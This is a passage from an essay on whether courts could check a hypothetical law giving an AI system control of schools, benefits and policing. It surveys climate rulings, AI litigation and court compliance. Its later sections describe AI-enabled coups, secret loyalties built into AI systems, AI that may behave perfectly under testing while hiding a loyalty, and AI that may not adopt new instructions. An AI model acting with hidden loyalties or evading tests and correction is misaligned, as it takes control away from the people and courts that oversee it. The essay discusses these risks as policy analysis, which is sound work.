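The judges had anticipated this, writing that courts cannot replace the action that legislatures and governments must take, but also that democracy is more than the will of the majority. Eckes (2025), in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, goes further, arguing that the ruling improved Swiss democracy by widening associations' access to the courts and requiring the state to quantify its fair share of the effort. The legal scholar Johannes Reich reads the ruling in terms of procedural due process. On these readings, voters still decide, but they have to do so knowing the figures. That is a good defence of the duty to calculate a budget, but it works less well for the requirement that targets be adequate, since people who know the figures may still prefer a weaker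 target.

The German ruling has also had critics. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in its concept of freedom over time. One difficulty is that the future restrictions result partly from the court's own interpretation. The warming is physically irreversible, but a later parliament would have to impose severe restrictions only because the court reads Article 20a as forbidding indefinite warming. A court that reads a strict duty into the constitution can then object to any present law that will make the duty painful to fulfil.

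The judges used the temperature limit parliament had set, and allowed parliament to change it if it did so openly and could justify any weaker goal. Like the judges in Korea and Strasbourg, they ordered better planning but did not set a figure for emissions. A mistaken order to plan does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so a court can reasonably order planning on weaker evidence.

### From carbon budgets to the example statute

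The climate rulings rest on an existing law, a foreseeable and irreversible burden, a right that someone already holds, and a duty to plan. Under version 1 of the example statute, a new majority could reverse the burden, so *Kalkar* is the closer precedent. Under that ruling, the legislature is responsible for its decision and must reconsider it if new dangers appear.

The religious community can still draw one argument from *Kalkar*. The judges accepted vague terms in the Atomic Energy Act because agencies and courts would give them a definite meaning. If the charter says that schools must treat every faith alike, and only the AI system decides what this requires, the legislature has arguably handed over a decision it had to make itself. A court that agreed would ask for a more detailed law, which might not suit the community any better.

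Version 2 looks most like *Neubauer*. Each caseworker or teacher the government lets go slightly reduces the country's ability to return to human administration, much as each tonne of carbon emitted reduces the remaining carbon budget. A court could leave the law in force and order the government to keep some trained staff, preserve its records, and rehearse paying benefits without the system. Such an order would be useful and would cost little compared with the harm of months of unpaid benefits.

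But the comparison is imperfect, because a government can train new caseworkers in a few years and cannot take back its emissions. The German judges also had a limit adopted by parliament, which a scientific body had converted into tonnes and an official council into a national share. Nobody has calculated how many caseworkers a country must keep to be able to reverse its decision, and no treaty sets a limit from which to start. Judges who would not enforce the carbon figure would probably not invent one for caseworkers. They could ask only whether the government had any serious plan for reversing the decision.

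The community would also have to explain what it stands to lose later. The German claimants could show that current emissions would force restrictions in the future, even if nobody's rights had been infringed yet. If the charter violates religious freedom, it does so from its first day, and the community can sue without having to predict later harm. If the charter doesn't violate religious freedom, the remaining loss is that later voters cannot easily choose something else, and everyone shares that loss.

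Version 3 takes that choice away completely, and German law already connects such a loss with the right to vote. When the judges in *Neubauer* introduced the idea of freedom over time, they cited their own earlier rulings on that right. In one of these, from 2011, citizens had challenged Germany's financial guarantees for indebted euro countries. The court upheld the guarantees, but held that the right to vote protects citizens against a parliament that gives away control of the budget and leaves later parliaments unable to decide. Version 3 would give away control of schools, benefits and policing in the same way. Any voter could complain, including one who had supported the charter. The right to vote is a much stronger basis for a complaint than Article 20a, which protects nature and animals and could cover an AI system only if read very broadly.

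The usual climate remedy would not work, however, because planning cannot make repeal possible while the system enforces a ban on it. *Held* is a better model, since the judges removed a single prohibition and left the policy to others. It would also be dangerous to follow the German and Korean practice of leaving a defective law in force until a deadline. Germany used up more of its carbon budget while parliament prepared the amendment, but parliament could still pass it. If the system in version 3 started work during the grace period, it could stop officials from carrying out the correction, so a court would have to prevent it from starting.

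*Neubauer* also offers some protection against a long security bill with an inconspicuous clause that treats repeal as sabotage. The judges refused to assume that parliament had changed its climate goal merely because it had passed a law inconsistent with it. A fundamental change had to be recognizable as one, so that the opposition and the public could debate it. A court could likewise refuse to read an ambiguous clause as permission to resist a repeal. A majority that wanted to ban repeal would then have to say so and defend the ban in public.

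Opponents of AI would find it much harder to win on a forecast alone, for example that version 1 will gradually turn into version 3. The court in *Kalkar* faced a similar prediction, that a new technology would narrow a country's political choices, and left the question to politicians. Opponents of a law authorizing superintelligence could cite the same ruling for the principle that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows. But someone would have to estimate that probability, and AI experts' estimates vary far more widely than the IPCC's range for carbon. A government that wanted to try the system in a few schools could call it a prototype, as in *Kalkar*, which would be a fair argument if the trial left the larger decision open. As in the Norwegian case, a court might then allow the trial but require a full assessment before the system took control of the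 police.

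## How courts have ruled on AI, and for whom

The AI cases that judges have decided so far concern laws and programmes that a legislature could change within a year or so, so they are most like version 1 of the example statute. They still show who goes to court over AI, which rights those people rely on and who tends to win.

### People against government systems

From 2014, Dutch law let agencies look for welfare and tax fraud with a program called SyRI (System Risk Indication). It pooled records on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and other matters, and used a secret risk model to flag people for investigation. The authorities ran it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the state.

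In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor anyone under suspicion could check how it worked. The judges also saw a risk that the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background.

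The Dutch constitution forbids judges to test a statute against the constitution, but requires them not to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty. Under the second rule, the Hague court refused to apply an act of parliament, which is strong review. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. In 2024 parliament passed a different law, which critics call Super SyRI, that lets public bodies, and in some cases private companies, pool data about suspected crime and fraud.

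Laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to use software to search several databases at once for connections that might help prevent a crime. Police in Hesse did this about 14,000 times a year with a program from the American company Palantir. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. The judges objected that police could use the software without any specific danger and on data that included witnesses and bystanders. They did not object to the software itself, but they required extra safeguards for self-learning systems because officials may be unable to trace how one reached its result.

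The court voided Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to amend its own. Hesse's parliament did so that summer, and the state's police kept the software. Other states have since passed similar laws, and the civil liberties group that organized the complaint has challenged Bavaria's.

In Britain, Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police after it used live facial recognition cameras to scan crowds in Cardiff while he was there. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020 because the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. The force had also not properly checked whether the software was less accurate for some races or for women. Parliament had never voted on the technology, so the ruling did not override a majority decision. The force wrote a new policy and later resumed scanning.

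Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to claim damages for a breach of due process under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. In Spain, a program called BOSCO uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to check which households qualify for a discount on electricity. The transparency group Civio found errors in its decisions and asked for the source code. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand it over, relying on the public's right of access to official information.

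Governments lost all five of these cases, although cases that governments lose attract more attention. Most of the claimants belonged to the diffuse groups Katyal worries about. Only the Dutch and German courts set legislation aside, and several of the governments could continue once they wrote tighter rules or revealed more about their methods. Under version 1, the religious community might likewise get reasons for each benefits decision, or limits on the data the system uses, but it would probably not get a different charter.

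The SyRI judgment could be more useful against version 3. The judges in The Hague counted the state's secrecy against the state. A court deciding whether the system would obey a vote for repeal could likewise hold it against the government if it refused to let independent engineers test the system. The community would then not have to prove how the software behaves, which it could hardly do from outside.

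Chile's ruling on brain data differs from these because the defendant was a company. The American firm Emotiv sells a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, and Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought one. Under Emotiv's free licence, the company kept his recordings and he could not export them. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court held that this violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

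The judges relied partly on a 2021 constitutional amendment about brain activity, which Girardi had promoted as a senator. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union also enforced a right that legislators had recently created. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. Neither court overruled a legislature, so Waldron would have little objection to either ruling.

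### Companies and speakers against AI laws

AI companies usually appear in court as defendants in disputes over training data or harm to users, but White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* notes that they now also sue to challenge new laws. In the United States they rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

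Laws against deceptive AI content in elections have done badly under this test. California passed two in 2024, and the challengers included Christopher Kohls, a satirist who had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign video. One law let people sue over deceptive content about candidates in the months around an election. In August 2025 a federal judge struck it down under the First Amendment. The other law made large platforms remove or label such content. The same judge struck it down without relying on a constitutional right, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

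A political committee in Montana altered candidates' photographs in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three of the candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* records that a federal judge found in September 2026 that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny because it was not narrow enough, although protecting elections was a compelling interest. The judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, but not against anyone else, because the Supreme Court had limited orders that protect people who have not sued. If a court treated the charter the same way, one congregation might win an exemption while the others waited for their own cases.

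These rulings fit Ely's theory well. Incumbent politicians had restricted what people may publish about candidates, including themselves, and judges reopened a channel of political debate. Some challengers were not companies, and mocking a candidate is close to the centre of what free speech protects. But delay can defeat even such a claim. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, left that state's election deepfake law in force. The state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for its suspension.

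Minnesota's law against "nudification" tools forbids companies to let users make a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts if the original photograph does not show them. Fines can reach $500,000. Legislators approved the law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The office also cites an estimate that Grok, an AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI sued in July, days before the law took effect, and argued that the law banned far too much speech. The Justice Department then filed in support of the company, Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

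To have a law suspended before trial, a challenger normally has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which a later judgment could not put right. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request, reasoning that a company that really feared such harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. He added that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against a harm that xAI did not dispute. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument.

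Four weeks later the Eighth Circuit suspended the law during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). An unexplained order is a poor answer to Waldron's citizen, who asks why a few judges should count for more than the people she elected. The court may still give a better answer when it decides the case.

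The ban faces serious objections. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, speaking on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), said it was close to strict liability, because a company could be fined even if the person pictured had consented or the company had tried to prevent the image. He thought this might also discourage companies from offering the technology for lawful purposes. In *Strict scrutiny stories*, Masnick and Gellis contrast the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including for journalism and medical treatment.

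Minnesota could therefore probably answer much of the criticism by requiring knowledge and a lack of consent. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify what state of mind a company must have before a state can hold it liable.

While the judges decide, the people in the pictures face the more permanent loss. A fake nude image can spread to places from which nobody can remove it, whereas xAI would lose one kind of image generation for some months and might risk a fine. But American judges generally treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable. In the Montana case, a serious First Amendment question was enough to make the remaining parts of the test favor the challengers. A company that can describe its product as speech therefore has an advantage in showing irreparable harm over someone trying to keep a protective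 law in force.

Courts have not resolved whether AI output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech in a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the point.

xAI has had less success in California, where a law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional, and in November the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a brief for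 that court, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organization supports the state. It argues that people need information about AI systems to make decisions as citizens. Each side can therefore appeal to the values behind free speech.

Colorado's legislature retreated from its 2024 AI Act before any judge ruled on it. The Act included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, which is close to the protection Katyal wants. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the Act's exemption for tools that promote diversity or make up for past discrimination violated the Equal Protection Clause (LexisNexis, 2026), which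 Congress had drafted after the Civil War with freed slaves in mind.

Within days, all sides asked the court to pause the case because legislators might change the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). In May, the state replaced the Act with a narrower one that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The change may make xAI's claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In October, Mills (2026) described enforcement as suspended while the attorney general prepared rules for the new law, which is due to start in January 2027 (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

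The Act also faced pressure beyond the lawsuit. Legislators had already amended it once, and EPIC notes that the governor had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Still, people at risk of unfair treatment by an algorithm lost a protection that no judge had found to violate anyone's rights.

| Law | Challenger | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| California, deceptive election content | Satirist and others | Struck down under the First Amendment |
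| California, platforms' duty to remove or label it | Platforms and others | Struck down under a federal statute |
| Montana, election deepfakes | Political committee | Suspended for the challengers only |
| Minnesota, election deepfakes | State legislator | Left in force during the lawsuit |
| Minnesota, nudification tools | xAI | Suspended during the appeal |
| California, training data summaries | xAI | Left in force during the appeal |
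| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | xAI and the Justice Department | Replaced before any ruling |

Judges have stopped four of these seven laws at least in part, but only one of the seven outcomes is a full decision that a law violated a constitutional right. Seven prominent cases are also a small and uneven sample. They support only the modest conclusion that free-speech claims have been an obstacle to AI laws, especially to those that restrict political expression.

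### A right to compute

Some legislators want to protect AI use directly. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Judges apply a similar test to censorship. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a similar one.

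Montana's Right to Compute Act is an ordinary statute, so it restrains agencies and towns much more than a later legislature, which could override it. In New Hampshire, legislators have proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution. An amendment there needs three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters. Removing it would take the same majorities, so slightly more than a third of voters could keep the right in place.

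The best argument for such a right is that it would guard against concentrated power. It would make it harder for a dominant institution to ban competing AI systems, as Finnveden and colleagues expect one to do, and a country where many people run their own capable systems may be harder for one system to control. But the right would also protect the developers of a dangerous system from a majority that wanted to stop them. If the harm were irreversible, an entrenched right could keep the legislature from acting in time. A court might find that preventing a catastrophe was a compelling interest, but the state would first have to prove its case about a technology that the developers understood better than it did.

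The religious community would gain very little from this right under any version of the statute, because the charter governs the state's own system and does not restrict private computing. At most, the right would let parents run a different AI tutor at home after school.

### Cases with no majority to overrule

In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, lists cyberattacks and catastrophic risks among their reasons. The suit rests on California's law against unfair business practices, though it resembles the attempt to block an irreversible decision that is at issue in this dispute. No legislature voted to build these systems. If the nonprofits won, the court would be applying a statute that the legislature could then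 change. The same is true in Florida, where the attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, as CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* reports.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns executive action. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Waldron does not object to courts reviewing officials in this way. The rulings matter to the company and to limits on military AI, but they have little bearing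 on whether judges should be able to overrule a legislature.

### The comparison with *Lochner*

Some of the company cases resemble *Lochner*. New York's legislature passed the limit on bakers' hours with no votes against it, and Minnesota's passed its ban almost unanimously, but neither law stayed in force. In both cases a business used a general freedom to challenge a law that protected people with much less power. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court relied on free speech to strike down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of prescription records for marketing. Justice Stephen Breyer feared that judges were reviving *Lochner* by treating ordinary business regulation as censorship.

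The comparison with the *Lochner* era is only partly fair. The Constitution mentions freedom of speech but not a general freedom of contract. Legislatures can also often repair an AI law. Minnesota could add a knowledge requirement and still ban most of what it wants to, while a New York legislature that wanted a ten-hour day for bakers could not have satisfied the Court by rewording the law, because the Court held that employers and workers were free to agree on longer hours. And judges have so far blocked only a tiny number of AI laws, compared with about 170 labour laws in the *Lochner* era. If the courts of appeal come to treat disclosure rules and anti-discrimination duties as restrictions on speech, the resemblance will be much closer.

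The same period produced the American precedent that would help the religious community most. In 1922 a narrow majority of Oregon's voters approved a law requiring nearly all children aged 8 to 16 to attend public schools. The Ku Klux Klan had campaigned for it, largely out of hostility to Catholic schools. A private military academy and an order of nuns that ran several schools sued, mainly as businesses that were already losing pupils. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court unanimously blocked the law more than a year before it was due to take effect. The Court relied on the constitutional clause it had used in *Lochner* and held that parents may direct their children's upbringing, a ruling it kept when it gave up *Lochner*.

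*Pierce* would be a strong precedent if the charter governed religious schools as well as public ones, because judges could act before the system started. It would help much less if parents could still choose a school outside the system, and not at all with policing or benefits. It also makes it hard to limit strong review to minorities rather than companies, since the parents won only because two organizations sued to protect their income. A country that gives the community this protection should expect AI developers to use it too. The evidence so far suggests that they are quick to sue and can afford to keep appealing.

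## Whether a court's ruling would hold

Oregon obeyed the ruling in *Pierce*, and the nuns kept their schools. Judges have no police or money of their own, so the religious community would need similar cooperation from the government that had just passed the example statute. When officials have refused to carry out a ruling, the people who won in court have often gained very little.

### Courts against lasting majorities

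The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), asked how often the US Supreme Court had protected minorities from a national majority. By then it had struck down parts of federal laws in 78 cases. Pollsters had measured public opinion for only a small part of that history, so Dahl used the House, Senate and president that passed a law as a stand-in for the national majority. He concentrated on the 38 cases in which the Court ruled within four years of the law's passage, when its supporters were probably still in power.

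Of these cases, 23 concerned major policies. Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted in 17 of them, and in five of the other six the law was about to expire or the majority behind it was already breaking up. The Court held out longest over child labour. Congress first restricted it in 1916, but the justices struck down that law by five votes to four in 1918. In 1922 they also struck down a tax with the same aim. Congress legislated again in 1938, and the Court accepted the new law in 1941, 25 years after the first.

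Dahl's explanation was that politicians choose the justices. A vacancy arose every 22 months on average, so a majority that kept winning elections could soon replace the judges who opposed it. He also found little sign that the Court had protected the weak. In about fifteen cases, it had used constitutional rights to help a privileged group against a weaker one, such as slaveholders against slaves. This supports Waldron's doubts about relying on sympathetic elites.

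In the best-known criticism, *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976), Casper objected that Dahl had left out state and local laws and had written just before the Court became much more active in protecting civil liberties. Dahl's count excludes *Brown*, for example, which concerned state laws. The omission matters less here because the example statute is a national law.

Hall and Ura (2015), in *Judicial Majoritarianism*, tested Dahl's claim on every important federal law passed between 1949 and 2008, including those the Court never considered. From the original votes, they estimated how strongly the politicians in office each year would have supported the law. In the year after a law passed, the Court had about a 1.7% chance of striking it down if support was high and a 3.5% chance if support was low. The justices produced this difference by choosing which cases to hear. The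 chance that they would hear a challenge fell from 9% to 3% as support rose. Once they took a case, support made no detectable difference to the result.

The pattern appeared only when the justices were ideologically distant from Congress. Hall and Ura infer that the justices avoid confrontations that might lead Congress to punish them or officials to ignore them, whereas Dahl thought they mostly shared the politicians' views. The study cannot measure motives directly, but under either explanation, a court in version 3 would have to rule soon after the vote, when the law's supporters were still in office and the court had the most reason to hold back. If 90% of voters later wanted repeal, the court would have public support, but the system would already control the police.

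Delay could still be valuable under version 1. If a court held out for 25 years, as the Supreme Court did over child labour, a generation of the community's children could finish school before the charter applied to them.

### School segregation before and after 1964

*Brown*, the usual example of a court ruling that changed society, changed very little for ten years in the places where segregation was strongest. In the 1963–64 school year, 1.2% of black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy attended a nonsegregated school, according to Gerald Rosenberg's article in the *Journal of Supreme Court History* (1999). By 1972–73 more than 91% did.

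In the first decade after *Brown*, officials gained more by resisting than by complying. By 1957 Southern states had adopted at least 136 laws and constitutional amendments to preserve segregation. Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas repeatedly defied court orders and won re-election by a landslide in 1958. Some judges responsible for enforcing the ruling also openly favoured segregation.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from segregated programmes, and a law passed the next year gave poor school districts much more federal money. Federal funds rose from 5–11% of Southern states' school budgets in 1963–64 to 12–28% in 1971–72. Districts desegregated quickly once officials threatened to withhold the money. Rosenberg concludes that the Supreme Court lacked the power to produce this change alone.

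According to Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts?*, Rosenberg expects compliance only when someone other than the court rewards it or punishes refusal, when a market can deliver what the court ordered, or when officials who already want to act can use the ruling as cover. Critics reply that he separates courts too sharply from politicians, who may act because a court has put an issue before them. They also ask how he can know what would have happened without the ruling.

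The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that *Brown* contributed indirectly to the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965. In his account, the ruling provoked a white backlash that brought hardline politicians to power in the South, and their violent suppression of protests at Birmingham and Selma turned national opinion in favour of the laws. If he is right, *Brown* mattered a great deal, but through events that no judge could have planned.

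Court orders, as well as federal money, helped desegregate Southern schools after 1964. The Civil Rights Project's *Black Segregation Matters* reports that the share of black students in the South who attended schools at least 90% non-white fell from 78% in 1968 to 24% in 1988. The share has since risen to 37%, which the organization attributes largely to a 1991 Supreme Court decision that allowed desegregation plans to end. So the courts seem to have had real influence once Congress and the executive supported them.

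The community could not count on that sequence under version 3. Ten years after *Brown*, Congress could still pass a law that made officials comply, but a legislature would have no means of enforcing an old ruling a decade after the system took over the police.

### Rights with an organization behind them

The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used statistics from more than 180 countries to compare what constitutions promise with how governments behave. As Dixon reports, they found that writing a right into a constitution has limited effect on average, except where an organization has a clear incentive to enforce it. Their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, adds survey experiments and case studies from five countries. It finds that constitutional protection is more effective for the rights to form unions and parties and to practise a religion than for free speech and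 freedom from torture, which people mostly exercise or need as individuals.

The direction of causation is uncertain, since a country with strong churches or unions may be more likely both to write down their rights and to respect them. Dixon adds that a new right can lead people to organize, and that averages may hide benefits to poor or marginalized groups. Still, the finding fits Ackerman's point about close communities. The religious community could raise money, find lawyers and make trouble for a government that ignored a ruling.

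Chilton and Versteeg do not think organizations can stop a government determined to repress them. They compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down. The delay might last until the next election in version 1, but in version 3 it would help only if the majority changed its mind before the system started.

### Captured courts and ignored orders

Hungary shows how quickly a majority can override a court. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. They gave themselves the power to choose constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. In 2011 parliament passed a law that took church status away from hundreds of religious communities. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in February 2013,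 and within weeks parliament wrote its power to recognize churches into the constitution. The 60% who support the charter could win a similar share of seats and respond to a ruling by amending the constitution.

In Poland, the government elected in 2015 put its own judges into Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled, and refused to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. The judges serve nine years, so they stayed when that government lost office in 2023. The new government then refused to publish the tribunal's rulings because it considered the tribunal unlawful. A majority can therefore control a court for longer than it controls the legislature, and people may reasonably disagree about whether obeying a captured court upholds the law.

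American officials have also been slow to obey court orders, or have disobeyed them. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration. In 57 of them, challengers or judges had accused the administration of defying or frustrating the courts. The administration denied defying them. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 court orders that he said the immigration enforcement agency had violated in 74 cases that month. Most of these orders concerned individual detainees, and a government would have far more reason to resist an order to abandon a flagship national law.

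The Supreme Court may not be eager to issue a ruling that protects minorities from permanent majority decisions about AI. Thomas Keck, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, finds that the Court has rarely protected democratic safeguards when they were under threat and has sometimes helped to weaken them.

Courts elsewhere have done better. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, run for a third term. He accepted the decision and left office that year. Dixon names Colombia and Brazil as countries where courts have helped preserve democracy in high-stakes cases. She thinks courts can slow would-be authoritarians and sometimes change a country's course, but leaders with enough time and support can get around almost any legal constraint. The Colombian case is encouraging for a challenge to version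 3, because the judges acted before the president's advantage became permanent. But Uribe still depended on soldiers, officials and voters who might have refused to follow him.

### If the state needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence without a coup or sudden takeover. States respond to citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need their taxes, work and willingness to serve. A government has a reason to fund schools if it needs skilled workers, and to avoid antagonizing soldiers' families if it needs an army. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the policing, elections could continue while these other pressures faded.

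They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often tax their people lightly and pay less attention to them. They also expect AI to make surveillance more effective, so that a government could predict and prevent protests. None of this requires an AI system to disobey. Competition with other states and the promise of cheaper administration would be enough to make governments replace people.

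Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about economic elites. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and governments built welfare states partly to head off revolution. If AI and robots could do the work and supply the military power, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms and little reason to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. He also warns that a few AI companies could pressure whole countries by cutting off access to their systems. If one of these companies ran a country's schools and benefits office, a court might hesitate to issue an order the company opposed. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

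Both arguments suggest that a government would have less reason to obey an unwelcome ruling. When a government defies a court today, officials can resign, workers can strike and taxpayers can refuse to pay. These responses would put much less pressure on a government that didn't need these people's work or taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. Citizens may notice the loss and vote to stop it while their votes still count. Norway shows that a state can grow rich on oil and stay democratic, although its democracy was well established before it found oil. Retired people in most democracies keep their pensions because they vote, even though the state no longer needs their work. Versions 1 and 2 leave this voting power in place. Version 3 removes it for schools, benefits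 and policing, so on those subjects the community would have neither votes nor economic usefulness to bargain with.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A leader who wants to ignore a court or seize power has always needed other people's help. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to him. Developers or other insiders could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

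Human discretion has not always helped courts, though. Southern school boards and governors used it to obstruct *Brown*. A system that reliably did what courts ordered would have desegregated those schools much sooner.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes building AI agents to obey the law even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. An agent working for the police, for example, would refuse an illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned about governments using AI agents as henchmen who would carry out any order. If the system in version 3 worked this way and accepted courts as the authority on what the law is, it would stop enforcing the ban on repeal as soon as a court struck the ban down, even if the ruling came after deployment.

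But unlike a coup, version 3 is lawful until a court rules otherwise. A law-following system would therefore enforce the ban if no court ruled against it, or if the majority had captured the court. It might also obey a cruel but valid law that some human officials would quietly decline to enforce. Lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, so the designers would have to decide how the system should act while a case was pending, and whose interpretation it should follow if the legislature and a court disagreed.

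Engineers would also have to show that the system worked as its designers said. The hedge fund experiment suggests that a system may not adopt new instructions, and one with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly in every test. A majority that wants its charter to be permanent also has little reason to buy a system that would abandon the charter on a judge's order. The legislature would have to require AI systems to obey courts before anyone proposed version 3, and version 3 could repeal that requirement unless the constitution protected it.

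### How long a case takes

Of the rulings Dahl studied that struck down federal laws, 30% came within two years of the law's passage and 52% came after more than four. The Court acted faster in important cases. Outside the New Deal, it struck down 15 major laws within four years of passage, 11 of them within two. These figures are old and cover only successful challenges, but the climate cases suggest that rulings still take years. The Korean claimants waited about four and a half years for theirs.

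Courts can be much quicker in an emergency. President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he returned the mills the same day.

AI systems change a good deal over such periods. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and its tasks mostly involve software. The last column below shows how much this length would grow if the pace continued.

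| Time before a ruling | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | Truman's seizure of the steel mills | 1.4 times |
| 15 months | Germany's climate law | About 18 times |
| 4 years | About half of the rulings Dahl studied took longer | About 10,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for four years, so the last figure is not a forecast. A government also can't replace its police as fast as laboratories release models, because it has to buy equipment, write rules and move people to other work. The comparison is more useful for judging evidence. If engineers tested the system for a trial and the court ruled 15 months later, the government might by then be using something far more capable. A finding that officials could safely disconnect the old system would be little evidence that they could safely disconnect the new one.

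Judges can assess version 3's ban on repeal from the text of the law, so outdated evidence would matter less in a challenge to that ban than in a challenge to version 1 or 2 that relied on predictions about the technology.

### Before, during and after deployment

If a court rules against the statute, or against the ban on repeal in version 3, whether the ruling can work depends on when it comes.

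| | Before the system starts | While it takes over | Once it runs everything |
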